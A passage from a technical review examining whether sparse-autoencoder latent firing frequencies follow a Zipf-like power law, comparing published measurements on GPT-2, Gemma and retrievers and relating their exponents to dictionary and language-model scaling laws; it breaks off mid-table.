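The training method affects the dictionary, as do the starting weights. On CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, Choi and colleagues found average similarities between runs of 0.27 for Matryoshka SAEs, 0.56 for TopK and 0.78 for ConSDL. A Matryoshka SAE trains the first part of its dictionary to work on its own, which encourages general latents. One ReLU latent for beer bottles corresponded to five ConSDL latents for details such as bottle necks and bubbles. The two dictionaries were the same size and similarly sparse, so the training method alone can determine whether a concept has one frequency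 or five.

### Whether the slope survives

A defender of the frequency explanation can accept all of this and still argue that the slope stays the same when individual frequencies change. This holds, at least approximately, in some cases. Splitting every feature evenly leaves the slope unchanged, and combining independent features in pairs changes it only slightly. If feature frequencies fall as i^(−s), the frequency of a pair depends on the product of the two ranks. The number of pairs with a product of at most x grows roughly as x ln x, so the sorted pair frequencies fall with a slope slightly below s, about 0.9s near x = 1,000.

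Peng and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence from real models. Their theory assumes a fixed set of features and predicts that larger SAEs with suitable sparsity recover more of them, in rough order of frequency. About 70% of the directions in their 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents, and more frequent latents were more likely to persist. Larger SAEs had about as many broad latents as smaller ones, and a longer tail of specific ones. By contrast, when the researchers clustered the same data with k-means, the clusters only became smaller as their number increased. If larger SAEs mainly split existing latents, their broad latents should disappear, as the large clusters did.

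SAEs trained on different collections of text also shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. This overlap is hard to explain if training creates latents arbitrarily.

However, a latent can persist while its frequency changes. Peng and colleagues counted directions as matching above a cosine similarity of 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. They also compared firing patterns, and 60% to 66% of latents persisted when they required a correlation of 0.7. But two rare latents can have that correlation, ignoring how strongly they fire, even if one fires half as often as the other and only when the other does. The theory also guarantees recovery of only a limited number of features. For s above 1, that number is proportional to N^(1−1/s), where N is the dictionary size. With s =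 1.5, a dictionary 1,000 times as large is guaranteed to recover only ten times as many features, although simulations recovered many more.

The slope is least reliable if the share of latents given to frequent features varies with the training method, because uneven splitting then changes the slope by different amounts for different methods. There is some evidence that the share does vary. Choi and colleagues grouped the latents of their CLIP dictionaries by direction and compared group sizes between runs. The rank correlation was 0.95 for ConSDL but 0.22 for Matryoshka SAEs, so some methods don't allocate latents consistently from one run to the next.

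Two runs with different latents could still produce the same frequency curve, but this wouldn't settle whether the curve comes from the data or the SAE, since the shared training method could be the cause. A better test would train SAEs on several sets of artificial features, each with a different frequency slope, and compare the slopes of the latents with those of the features. Equally frequent features would be especially useful, because any consistent slope among the latents, beyond sampling noise, would have to come from the SAE. Choi and colleagues' experiments already include this setting, so the comparison would require little more than counting how often each latent fires.

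## Do measured firing frequencies follow a power law?

In four published measurements on real models, firing frequencies fall roughly as a power law over part of the ranking. In two of them, the rarest latents fire less often than the power law predicts. The reported rank exponents range from 0.57 to 1.20. Between rank 100 and rank 10,000, frequency falls 14-fold with an exponent of 0.57 and 250-fold with an exponent of 1.20.

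### The published measurements

Ayonrinde fitted the offset law, p_i ∝ 1/(i + b)^s, to TopK SAEs that Gao and colleagues had released. For activations of GPT-2 small's size, he found s of about 1.0 and b of about 6.8. The fit's R², the share of the variation that the fitted curve accounts for, was 0.982, or 0.996 for ranks 100 to 20,000.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard trained three TopK SAEs on an early layer of Gemma-2-2b. They fitted straight lines without an offset and found slopes of 1.00 to 1.20, slightly shallower for larger dictionaries. Michaud and colleagues measured much lower slopes in two of the Gemma Scope SAEs and used them to speculate about feature frequencies, "assuming it's even a power law".

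In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on dense retrievers, which are models that turn text into vectors so that a search can compare meanings. They then treated the latents as words and ranked documents with BM25, a standard formula that gives rare words more weight. BM25 worked without adjustment, and they attribute this to the latents having frequencies that resemble those of words. Over MS MARCO, a large text collection for search research, the latent frequencies were "not a perfect fit" to Zipf's law. Their curve had a flat top and fell less steeply than the curve for words.

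| Source | Model | SAE type and latents | Tokens counted | Ranks fitted | Slope s | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayonrinde | GPT-2 small | TopK, size not stated | 100 million | All; also 100–20,000 | About 1.0, offset 6.8 | R² 0.982; 0.996 for 100–20,000 |
| Peter and Søgaard | Gemma-2-2b | TopK, 16k, 32k and 65k | 100,000 | Central region, limits not stated | 1.00–1.20 | R² 0.868–0.887 |
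| Michaud and colleagues | Gemma 2 | JumpReLU, 16k | Not stated | 100–10,000 | 0.74 | None given |
| Michaud and colleagues | Gemma 2 | JumpReLU, 32k | Not stated | 100–10,000 | 0.57 | None given |
| Clavié and colleagues | Nomic retriever | TopK, 32,768 | Whole MS MARCO collection | None | None given | Visual comparison |

The retriever result isn't directly comparable with the others, because BM25 uses the number of documents containing a term. If a latent fires independently on 10% of tokens, it will appear in nearly every 60-token document, compared with 45% of documents for a latent that fires on 1% of tokens and about 6% for one that fires on 0.1%. A hundredfold range of firing frequencies shrinks to a 17-fold range of document frequencies, and the curve flattens at the top. If the published curve counts documents, this compression could explain both its flat top and its shallow fall.

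Peter and Søgaard also report two other power laws that are easy to confuse with this one. The first is in the eigenvalues of the decoder's covariance matrix, which measure how widely the latents' directions spread along each axis of activation space. Its slopes are 0.54 to 0.72, almost the same as Michaud and colleagues' range for firing frequencies. But the eigenvalues depend only on the decoder's weights, so they would not change if every latent fired equally often. The second is in the mean squared activation, which combines how often a latent fires with how strongly. Its slopes are 1.03 to 1.27, and it fits less well, with R² between 0.741 and 0.857.

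The Zipfian default in *SynthSAEBench* rests partly on Ayonrinde's result, so it isn't a separate measurement.

### The offset at the top

In the earlier example of an SAE with 32,768 latents and 32 active per token, a plain 1/i law would make the top latent fire on 290% of tokens, which is impossible. With b = 6.8, the sum of 1/(i + b) over the whole dictionary is 8.41, so the constant C is 32/8.41, or 3.81. The top latent's frequency is then 3.81/7.8, or about 49%.

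The value of b must depend at least partly on the SAE. With 64 active latents instead of 32, the same curve would put the top latent's frequency at 98%, and with 128 it would exceed 100%. Peter and Søgaard's largest SAE has 65,536 latents with 256 active, so a law with s = 1 would need b to be at least 33. Ayonrinde's procedure for turning the curve into frequencies caps them, which flattens the top of the curve in such cases.

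An offset of 6.8 also can't explain the disagreement about slopes. It lowers the local slope to 0.13 at the first rank, but the average slope between ranks 100 and 10,000 is still 0.99. Michaud and colleagues measured slopes of 0.57 and 0.74 over the same ranks.

### Why R² is weak evidence

Sorting features by frequency always produces a falling curve, and a straight line accounts for most of the variation in almost any smooth falling curve. The points are also concentrated among the rarest features on a logarithmic rank axis. In a fit to ranks 1 to 20,000, half of the points lie beyond rank 10,000, in the last 7% of the axis. The first 100 ranks cover nearly half of the axis but contain only 0.5% of the points.

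A straight line can fit frequencies closely on logarithmic axes even when they don't follow a power law. In a lognormal distribution, for example, the logarithms of the frequencies follow a bell curve, and the plot of frequency against rank on logarithmic axes gets steeper throughout. For 32,768 latents with exactly lognormal frequencies, a straight line fitted to ranks 100 to 10,000 has an R² of about 0.98, however wide the bell curve is. Yet the plot is about 2.7 times as steep at rank 10,000 as at rank 100.

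Ayonrinde's R² of 0.996 is higher than this. Over ranks 100 to 20,000, the same lognormal would give an R² of only about 0.96. If he calculated R² on logarithmic frequencies, and the dictionary had roughly 32,768 latents, the middle of his curve is straighter than a lognormal's. This is the best evidence for a power law among the four measurements.

The Gemma results look different. A power law has the same slope over any range of ranks, but the slope fitted to a bending curve depends on the range. Michaud and colleagues used the same ranks for both SAEs, but rank 10,000 is 61% of the way down the smaller dictionary and only 31% of the way down the larger. If both had lognormal frequencies whose natural logarithms had a standard deviation of 1.08, a straight-line fit to ranks 100 to 10,000 would give slopes of 0.74 for the smaller dictionary and 0.58 for the larger. The measured slopes are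 0.74 and 0.57.

The same lognormal, fitted over all its ranks, would give a slope of 0.97 with an R² of 0.82. Peter and Søgaard's values are not far from that, with slopes of 1.00 to 1.20 and an R² just under 0.9. The three sets of slopes on Gemma dictionaries could therefore come from one curve that steepens with rank, with no power law in any of them. This doesn't establish that the frequencies are lognormal, since the SAEs differ in design and training and any curve that steepens with rank would behave similarly.

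### Testing a power law against its rivals

Statisticians have warned about such fits for a long time. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* describes straight-line fits to logarithmic data as potentially "grossly erroneous" and recommends maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, built a full procedure around this method. Applied to firing frequencies, it would run as follows:

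1. Choose a minimum frequency p_min above which the law might hold, and estimate the exponent from the latents above it.
2. Measure the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic). Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted law, fit each in the same way, and find the share with a larger gap. If the share is 0.1 or less, reject the power law.
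3. Calculate how probable the data are under the power law and under each rival distribution. If the ratio differs clearly from 1, it favours one of them.

Their estimator becomes very simple in terms of the rank exponent. If n latents have frequencies p_1 to p_n above the minimum, then

ŝ = (1/n) [ln(p_1/p_min) + … + ln(p_n/p_min)]

The estimate ŝ is the average logarithm of the ratio of firing frequency to the threshold, taken over the n latents above the threshold. Its standard error is about ŝ/√n. With 10,000 latents, that is about 1% of the estimate, so the limited number of latents can't explain a difference between 0.57 and 1.20.

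Clauset and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 artificial values with a histogram exponent of 2.5, which corresponds to s = 0.67. Straight-line fits to histograms gave exponents between 1.2 and 1.5. Fits to the ranked list, which is how Peter and Søgaard and Michaud and colleagues measured their slopes, did much better, giving 2.57 for whole-number data and 2.49 for continuous data. But the stated errors for the ranked-list fits were much too small. The estimate of 2.57 had a stated error of 0.006 but was off by 0.07. Maximum likelihood gave 2.49 and 2.50, each with a stated error of 0.02. So fitting a ranked list can recover the slope of a power law quite well, but it doesn't show whether the data follow a power law.

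Common alternatives include the lognormal and a truncated power law, in which an exponential factor makes the largest values rarer. Here the largest values are the frequencies of the most active latents, which already have an upper limit of 100%. The disputed part of the curve covers the least frequent latents, which the first step of the procedure can discard. If the cutoff p_min falls at rank 10,000 in a dictionary of 65,536 latents, a power law could pass every test while describing only the most frequent 15% of the dictionary.

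A useful test therefore needs rivals that cover the rare end too. One is a lognormal fitted to every latent. Another is a power law with a cutoff in rank:

p_i ∝ (i + b)^(−s) e^(−i/r)

With r = 24,000, latents at rank 24,000 would fire at 37% of the frequency that the plain law predicts. For large dictionaries, comparing rival fits is more informative than the pass-or-fail test in the second step, because with tens of thousands of latents the test would reject the power law for even a trivial departure.

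### The shape of the histogram

A histogram of log frequency makes the rare end easier to see than a ranked curve does. If p_i = C i^(−s), the number of latents that fire more often than p is

n(p) = (C/p)^(1/s)

Each tenfold range of frequency therefore contains 10^(1/s) times as many latents as the range above it. This factor is 10 for s = 1, about 7 for s = 1.2, and about 57 for s = 0.57. The histogram should keep rising towards lower frequencies and then end abruptly at the rarest latent. For s = 1, about 90% of latents would have frequencies within a factor of ten of the rarest latent's frequency.

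A lognormal would instead produce a single hump, with few latents at either extreme.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) published such histograms in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of SAEs on a small one-layer language model. Their histograms have a main hump and a separate cluster of latents with extremely low frequencies, rather than continuing to rise. In the SAE they studied most closely, this cluster held about 7% of the latents, and another 4% were dead. Neither a single power law nor a single lognormal can produce two humps with a gap between them.

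The low cluster may consist of latents that never became useful. In a ReLU SAE, whenever such a latent fires, the L1 penalty pushes it to fire less, with no improvement in reconstruction to offset the penalty. Its frequency would not stabilize, so its place in the histogram would depend mainly on when training stopped.

Even without the cluster, the histogram has a hump where a power law would produce a steady rise. But the features themselves could still have power-law frequencies. If the latents for the rarest features failed during training, they would be missing from the left of the histogram, leaving a hump. The falling tail in ranked curves could have the same cause.

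### How many tokens a measurement needs

In a sample of 100,000 tokens, the lowest possible nonzero measurement of a latent's firing frequency is one in 100,000. A latent whose true frequency is one in 100,000 has a 37% chance of not firing in the sample. A latent that fires on average once in a million tokens has a 90% chance of not firing, and if it does fire, its measured frequency will be at least ten times too high. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, a fit on logarithmic axes has to leave out latents that never fired in the sample.

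Measuring a feature's frequency accurately requires many more firings than detecting the feature does. If firings are independent, the typical error in a count of m is √m, so reducing the typical error to 10% requires about 100 firings. The table gives the number of tokens needed for the expected count to reach 1 and 100.

| Firing frequency | Tokens for one expected firing | Tokens for 10% accuracy |
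|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 1 billion |

Such rare latents exist. Song and colleagues, for example, found more than a hundred pairs of latents in which at least one of the two fired between 0.1 and 2.4 times per million tokens. Peter and Søgaard could not have measured any of these rare latents with their sample.

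Even so, this simple kind of counting noise doesn't explain the sharp fall in their tail. They kept the ratio of active latents to dictionary size at 1 in 256, so the average latent fired about 390 times in the sample. Under a law with s = 1, even the rarest latent in their largest SAE should have fired at least 30 times. If firings are independent, a sharp drop below that level is a real departure from the law.

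However, firings are unlikely to be independent. A latent for a topic such as archaeology may fire many times in one passage and never in the next hundred. Peter and Søgaard trained on passages of up to 512 tokens. If their test text had the same format, 100,000 tokens was about 200 passages, too few to include most specialised topics. Many latents could then have had low counts by chance, even if their long-run frequencies followed the power law. A larger sample of separate documents would distinguish this from a real departure from the law.

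### Two readings of the falling tail

In Ayonrinde's data, the tail falls below the fitted curve from about rank 20,000. He interprets this as a training problem in which a latent that fires rarely receives few updates, so it stays less useful than others, fires even less, and may eventually die. He calls a latent "dying" if it is in the least frequent quarter of the dictionary and fires less than 60% as often as the fitted curve predicts for its rank.

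Ayonrinde extends the auxiliary loss that revives dead latents to cover dying ones too. SAEs trained with this loss had fewer dead latents than SAEs trained without it, which supports the idea that extra training can rescue some latents in the tail. The result does not show that the rescued latents belong on a Zipf curve, because Ayonrinde uses that curve to choose which latents the loss applies to.

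The change during training is more direct evidence. The frequencies departed from the fitted curve at about rank 3,000 at initialisation and at about rank 24,000 after training. If training keeps moving this break outwards, an undertrained tail is a natural explanation for it. That would also fit Peter and Søgaard's SAEs, which trained on only 50 million tokens, so a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens would have fired about 500 times during training.

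The same comparison makes it harder to interpret the curve as a description of the language model's features. About 3,000 of the SAE's latents already followed the curve at initialisation, before the SAE had learned anything. Random directions fire at different rates because activations vary much more along some directions than others, so part of the curve's frequent end may reflect the overall shape of the activations.

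Ayonrinde's third piece of evidence comes from Feature Choice SAEs, in which each latent has a fixed quota of tokens per batch and fires on the tokens that match it best. Quotas that followed a Zipf curve with s fixed at 1 beat equal quotas by more than 10% on loss recovered, which measures how well the language model still predicts text when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions. He takes this as evidence that natural features are not equally frequent.

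The result supports unequal frequencies, but it is much weaker support for Zipf's law in particular, because equal quotas were the only alternative tested. Lognormal quotas with a similar spread might have done just as well. He also trains these SAEs without quotas first and imposes the quotas afterwards. By then the latents have presumably settled into unequal frequencies, so equal quotas would disrupt them more than Zipfian ones would.

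On the other reading, the tail falls because the frequencies follow some other distribution, such as a lognormal, and more training would not straighten it. Splitting and absorption could also bend the curve at either end. If the tail is undertrained, the break should move to lower frequencies as the number of training tokens grows, but if the tail comes from the features themselves, the break should stay at about the same frequency once the SAE has trained for long enough. Ayonrinde's comparison between the beginning and end of training can't distinguish these readings, because the break could move at first under either one.

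### What could produce a Zipf law

Even if a careful test confirmed a power law with s near 1, several processes could have produced it. Ayonrinde suggests two. The first is that features, by analogy with words, inherit Zipfian frequencies from language. The second is preferential attachment, in which latents that fire often early in training receive the most updates, improve fastest and end up firing on still more tokens. The curve would be informative about the language model under the first explanation, but largely a product of SAE training under the second.

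Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2014), in *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data*, describe a more general way for Zipf's law to arise. They show that the law is equivalent to a flat distribution of log frequency among the words in running text, meaning that a word picked at random from a text is equally likely to come from any band of log frequency of a given width. Rarer words each appear less often, but there are enough of them to make up the difference.

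Mixing groups with different typical frequencies can produce this flatness even if no group follows Zipf's law by itself. Aitchison and colleagues illustrate this with parts of speech. Words such as "the" and "this" form a small group with very high frequencies, while nouns form a large group of mostly rare words. All words together follow Zipf's law, although individual parts of speech do not. Differences between parts of speech accounted for 58% of the variance in log frequency.

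Mixing different kinds of latents could also produce an approximate power law in a dictionary. Imagine 10 latents that each fire on 10% of tokens, 100 that fire on 1% and 1,000 that fire on 0.1%. Each group contributes one firing per token on average, so the ranked curve descends in steps along a line with a slope of about 1, even though no group follows a power law by itself. Real dictionaries do contain different kinds of latents. Clavié and colleagues used a language model to classify the latents of their retrievers, and found that about a third responded to particular words, about 10% to narrow concepts and most of the rest to broad topics. They don't report whether the typical frequency differs between these groups, so we can't tell whether mixing explains their curve.

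*Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (Allegri, Nauta and De Domenico, preprint, July 2026) goes further in discounting special mechanisms. In its model, each component of a system (a word, a species, a gene) has a hidden rate, and an observer counts how often each one appears in a finite sample. If the rates have a heavy tail, sorting the counts gives Zipf's law.

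The argument leaves the main question about SAEs open because it assumes a heavy tail instead of explaining it. Allegri and colleagues acknowledge that the origin of heavy tails lies beyond their model. They recommend treating the law as a baseline and trying to explain the exponent and any departures from the law. Published measurements of firing frequencies are least reliable on those two points.

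### A measurement that would settle the form

The Gemma Scope SAEs are public, so researchers could remove much of the uncertainty without training anything new. Running a two-billion-parameter model over a billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, or some hours on one modern AI chip. That would be enough to measure the frequency of a latent that fires once in ten million tokens to within about 10%, or somewhat less precisely if its firings cluster in a few documents.

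The sample should contain many separate documents, split at random into one half for ranking the latents and another for measuring their frequencies, as Piantadosi does for words. Uncertainty estimates should come from resampling whole documents, not tokens. The analysis should include latents that never fire and compare the likelihoods of an offset power law, a lognormal and a power law with a cutoff over the entire dictionary.

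Running this on dictionaries of several sizes, trained on the same layer at the same sparsity, would test whether the slope stays constant as the range of ranks changes. A power law predicts that it will, while a lognormal predicts a shallower slope for larger dictionaries over any fixed range of ranks. Training SAEs of a single size on, say, 50 million, 500 million and 5 billion tokens would test whether undertraining causes the falling tail. If it does, the tail should straighten as the number of tokens increases, and the break should move to rarer latents.

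## Do the exponents agree?

To support the frequency explanation, firing frequencies must follow a power law with the right slope, s. If a language model and an SAE both learn the most frequent features first, the same number, alpha = s − 1, should determine how feature frequencies fall with rank, how the language model's excess loss falls with parameters, and how the SAE's error falls with dictionary size. The published values match only loosely. Several measured slopes are at or below 1, where alpha is zero or negative and the theory no longer predicts a power law in the loss.

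### Slopes above, at and below 1

Suppose that there are F features in total, with frequencies proportional to i^(−s), and that a network or dictionary has learned the n most frequent. The unlearned share of the total frequency is

R = ((n+1)^(−s) + … + F^(−s)) / (1 + 2^(−s) + … + F^(−s))

If s is above 1 and F is much larger than n, this is the power law that the quantization model uses:

R ≈ n^(−α) / (α ζ(1+α))

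If s is exactly 1, the sum up to F is about ln F + 0.577, so

R ≈ ln(F/n) / (ln F + 0.577)

Each tenfold increase in n now removes a fixed amount of the total frequency instead of a fixed fraction of what remains.

If s is below 1, the sum up to n is about n^(1−s)/(1−s), and

R ≈ 1 − (n/F)^(1−s)

Here a network's loss depends only on the fraction of all features it has learned. We can't work out the loss of a network that has learned a million features unless we also know the total number of features.

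| Slope s | 1 million learned of 100 million | 10 million learned of 100 million | 1 million learned of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 24% | 12% | 32% |
| 0.74 | 70% | 45% | 84% |

Making the list of features ten times longer adds 14 percentage points to the unlearned share at s = 0.74 but hardly changes it at s = 1.34.

Theories of scaling often assume an exponent above 1 so that totals stay finite. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), for example, ranks features by importance and requires an exponent above 1 to keep their total importance finite. This requirement is a mathematical convenience, since any finite list of features has a finite total whatever the exponent.

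A slope of s = 1 could still produce a curve that looks like a power law over a limited range. On logarithmic axes, the curve's local slope is 1/ln(F/n), where F is the number of features and n is the number of latents. When F/n is about 500, this equals 0.16, the exponent that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 dictionaries with 32 active latents. For a dictionary one sixteenth as large, the local slope would be 0.11. The curve therefore gets steeper as the dictionary grows, whereas the GPT-4 curves flatten.

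### The published values

The language-model exponents come from three fits. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) found that loss fell as parameters increased, with an exponent of 0.076. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) found 0.34 for the Chinchilla family. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil et al., 2024) refitted the Chinchilla law and found 0.35.

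The table converts each measurement to alpha. The last column gives the share of the excess loss or reducible error that would remain after a tenfold increase in parameters or latents.

| Measurement | Model | Reported exponent | Alpha | Left after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | GPT-2 small | s of about 1.0 | About 0 | No power law |
| Firing frequency | Gemma-2-2b | s = 1.00–1.20 | 0–0.20 | 63–100% |
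| Firing frequency | Gemma 2 (Gemma Scope) | s = 0.57 and 0.74 | −0.43 and −0.26 | No power law |
| Mean squared activation | Gemma-2-2b | s = 1.03–1.27 | 0.03–0.27 | 54–93% |
| Dictionary error, 32 active latents | GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 69% |
| Dictionary error, 128 active latents | GPT-4 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 60% |
| Loss against parameters | Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.076 | 84% |
| Loss against parameters | Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.34 | 46% |
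| Loss against parameters | Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.35 | 45% |

No model appears in all three groups, so some of the disagreement could come from real differences between models. The language-model exponents also differ by a factor of more than four. A theory that has to match either 0.076 or 0.34 is hard to disprove, so the overlap between the ranges is weak evidence for it.

### Reading the Gemma Scope slopes

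Michaud and colleagues read their Gemma Scope slopes of 0.57 and 0.74 as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, but they define α as the slope minus 1, which would make it negative. They probably forgot to subtract the 1, since their values are close to the slopes.

The slip doesn't affect the paper's derivations, simulations or experiments on circles and spheres. It appears in an appendix that presents the estimate as speculation and includes the caveat that absorption, composed latents and tiling could all distort it. But the slip matters for the paper's main question, whether SAEs waste latents on manifolds. They do if α is larger than β, the exponent with which the loss on one manifold falls, and for some spheres β was only about 0.05.

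The earlier calculation assumed a dictionary of 100 million latents in which the most frequent feature is a manifold with β = 0.05 and all the others are discrete. The next table repeats it for other values of α. These include 0.07 and 0.34, which come from language-model scaling laws, because the appendix also considers them.

| α | Where it comes from | Latents on the manifold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The appendix's reading of the slopes | 97 million |
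| 0.34 | Chinchilla scaling law | 85 million |
| 0.07 | Kaplan scaling law | 8 million |
| −0.26 | The slope of 0.74 under the paper's definition | 25,000 |

Taken at face value, the Gemma Scope slopes imply that the waste is negligible. With s = 0.74, the most frequent feature is about 800,000 times as frequent as the hundred-millionth, compared with a trillion times for s = 1.5. Refining the most frequent feature therefore soon becomes less useful than learning a new one. But the same correction removes the frequency explanation of the dictionary scaling law, because that explanation needs α to be positive.

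That explanation requires the features to have a steeper slope than the latents, which uneven splitting doesn't easily provide. If the number of latents per feature is proportional to p^θ and sθ is below 1, the slope formula given earlier never moves a slope from one side of 1 to the other, so features with s = 1.3 can't produce latents with s = 0.74. A slope can cross 1 if sθ is above 1, but in the allocation model most of the latents then go to manifolds, and most of the dictionary isn't finding new features.

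The curve might also steepen beyond rank 10,000, where the measurement stopped. Peter and Søgaard found a steeper tail in their own Gemma dictionaries. If this curve also steepens, the rarest features could have a local slope above 1 and a small total frequency, but no single alpha would describe the whole list.

### Weighting by squared activation

Firing frequency is also not quite the right quantity to compare with reconstruction error, which depends on squared strength as well as frequency. If the decoder directions have length 1 and are at right angles, deleting latent i adds an average error of

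p_i × (mean of h_i² when the latent is active) = mean of h_i² over all tokens

A latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens with a strength of 10 matters as much as one that fires on 10% of tokens with a strength of 1. The slope of the mean squared activation should therefore match the dictionary scaling law.

An experiment in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* supports this weighting. Peter and Søgaard ranked the latents of trained SAEs by either firing frequency or mean squared activation, kept only the top-ranked ones, and reduced the number of active latents in proportion. Ranking by mean squared activation gave lower reconstruction error at every size they tried.

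Their slopes for this quantity, 1.03 to 1.27, give an alpha of 0.03 to 0.27. The dictionary exponents for GPT-4 fall inside that range, which makes this the best match between latents and a dictionary scaling law in the published data. The match is still loose because the range is wide. Halving the reducible error takes 13 times as many latents at alpha = 0.27 and about ten billion times as many at alpha = 0.03.

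The comparison also assumes that the straight line continues past a dictionary's last latent, because the scaling exponent depends on features the dictionary lacks. The measured values already fall below the line before that point. If the values for features outside the dictionary kept falling that steeply, the error would drop faster than the fitted alpha implies, but the GPT-4 error drops more and more slowly.

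Weighting by strength could in principle bring the Gemma Scope slopes above 1 too. For that, the mean squared strength of active latents would have to fall more than 3-fold between ranks 100 and 10,000 in the smaller SAE, and more than 7-fold in the larger. Peter and Søgaard's two ranges of slopes differ by less than 0.1 at either end, which would be a change of less than 1.6-fold over the same ranks. But their SAEs had a different design, so only a direct measurement on Gemma Scope would show whether this happens.

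### The constant changes the exponent

An exponent is hard to interpret unless you know whether the fit included a constant. With 32 active latents, the GPT-4 law has an exponent of 0.16 for the reducible error, plus a large constant. Fitting a power law without a constant to the total error between 1 million and 16.8 million latents would give an exponent of about 0.06.

The same happens with language models. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) points out that some published fits leave out the constant and therefore significantly underestimate the exponents. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their parameter law without a constant, while Hoffmann and colleagues included one, so the difference in formula may explain part of the gap between their exponents, 0.076 and 0.34.

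The exponents should therefore be compared only when both fits include a constant or both omit it. Without constants, the dictionary exponent is about 0.06 and the language-model exponent is 0.076, which seems like close agreement. With constants, they are 0.16 to 0.22 and 0.34, respectively. The second comparison is the relevant one because alpha describes only the excess over the irreducible loss, and no model can predict text perfectly. The exponents in the first comparison are close mainly because a constant flattens any curve, so fits that omit it give smaller exponents.

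### Parameters against data

The quantization model also predicts that if the parameter exponent is α, the data exponent is α/(1 + α), which is smaller than α for any positive α. Testing this prediction requires neither an SAE nor a count of quanta.

| Fit | Parameter exponent | Predicted data exponent | Measured data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
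| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Only the original Chinchilla fit has the exponents in the right order, and the prediction is quite good for that fit. But Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same law to data recovered from the same experiments and found the opposite order. The agreement is therefore weak evidence for the prediction, since it depends on which analysis of one data set we accept.

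As with SAEs, the relation implies that training length should grow faster than size. Here it should grow as M^(1+α), where M is the number of parameters. With α = 0.34, a model with ten times the parameters should get 22 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues instead recommended increasing parameters and tokens at comparable rates, and the refitted exponents imply about nine times the tokens for ten times the parameters.

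Defenders can repair the prediction by letting rarer quanta take up more parameters. If the number of parameters for quantum k grows as k^γ, the parameter exponent falls to α/(1 + γ). In the Besiroglu fit, the data exponent of 0.37 gives α = 0.59, and matching the parameter exponent then requires γ of about 0.68. The thousandth quantum would take up about 110 times as many parameters as the most common one. That ratio is conceivable, but nobody has measured it, and if γ can be chosen to fit, the two exponents no longer test the theory.

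#### Tests from 2026

When the slope of the frequencies is known, the data relation works well. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives a data exponent of (s − 1)/s, which is the same as α/(1 + α), and compares it with measurements for five slopes. (Its alpha is s here.)

| Slope s | Predicted data exponent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.231 | 0.240 |
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.340 |
| 1.7 | 0.412 | 0.430 |
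| 1.9 | 0.474 | 0.490 |
| 2.1 | 0.524 | 0.550 |

The average error is small, at 0.015, and much smaller than the error for training steps on multitask sparse parity. The paper describes the small error as confirmation that its assumptions hold strictly, but "strictly" is too strong, because all five measurements are above the prediction and the largest gap is at the steepest slope. The result can't show whether natural text has a frequency slope of this kind.

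Results on language data are less favourable. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* measured both exponents for two-layer transformers on four datasets derived from language, one of them based on bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens). The parameter exponent changed steadily with the dataset's entropy (its unpredictability), while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. If both exponents came from the same alpha, they should have changed together. For example, if the parameter exponent rose from 0.5 to 1, the data exponent should have risen from 0.33 to 0.5.

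There may also be no single exponent to compare. Minniti and colleagues split each of their fitted ranges in two and fitted the halves separately. In every experiment the later half had the smaller exponent, although each half covered only about a factor of two in the amount of training. A finite list of quanta can't easily explain this, because running out of quanta should make the excess loss fall faster. Minniti and colleagues conclude that a high R² over the full range doesn't establish a constant exponent. Few published scaling exponents have been checked in a similar way, and differences of a few hundredths between them may mean nothing.

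### A joint law for parameters and data

The most favourable recent evidence for the quantization model comes from *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, published in June 2026. Xu, Wu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of unique text, from 100 to 400 million tokens. They tuned the number of passes over the text, the learning rate and the weight decay for each of the 20 combinations.

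The Chinchilla law adds one term for parameters and another for data:

L = E + A/M^a + B/D^b

This implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for every model size. In the experiments, the benefit of extra data grew with the size of the model. The quantization model predicts such an interaction, because a network has only one stock of learned quanta and either resource can limit it. Writing D for the number of unique tokens, the quanta law is

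L = E + (A/M + B/D^(1/(1+α)))^α

The paper's own version, SoftQ, adds a constant ρ that controls how sharply the limit switches from parameters to data:

L = E + (A/M^ρ + B/D^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

With ρ = 1, this is the quanta law. As ρ increases, the number of learned quanta approaches the lower of the two limits.

The comparison also included a law from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) that discounts repeated tokens and excess parameters. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the predicted loss. For the fourth column, the researchers fitted each law to the three smaller data budgets and used it to predict the loss at the largest.

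| Law | Fitted constants | All 20 combinations | Predicting 400 million tokens | Independent data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
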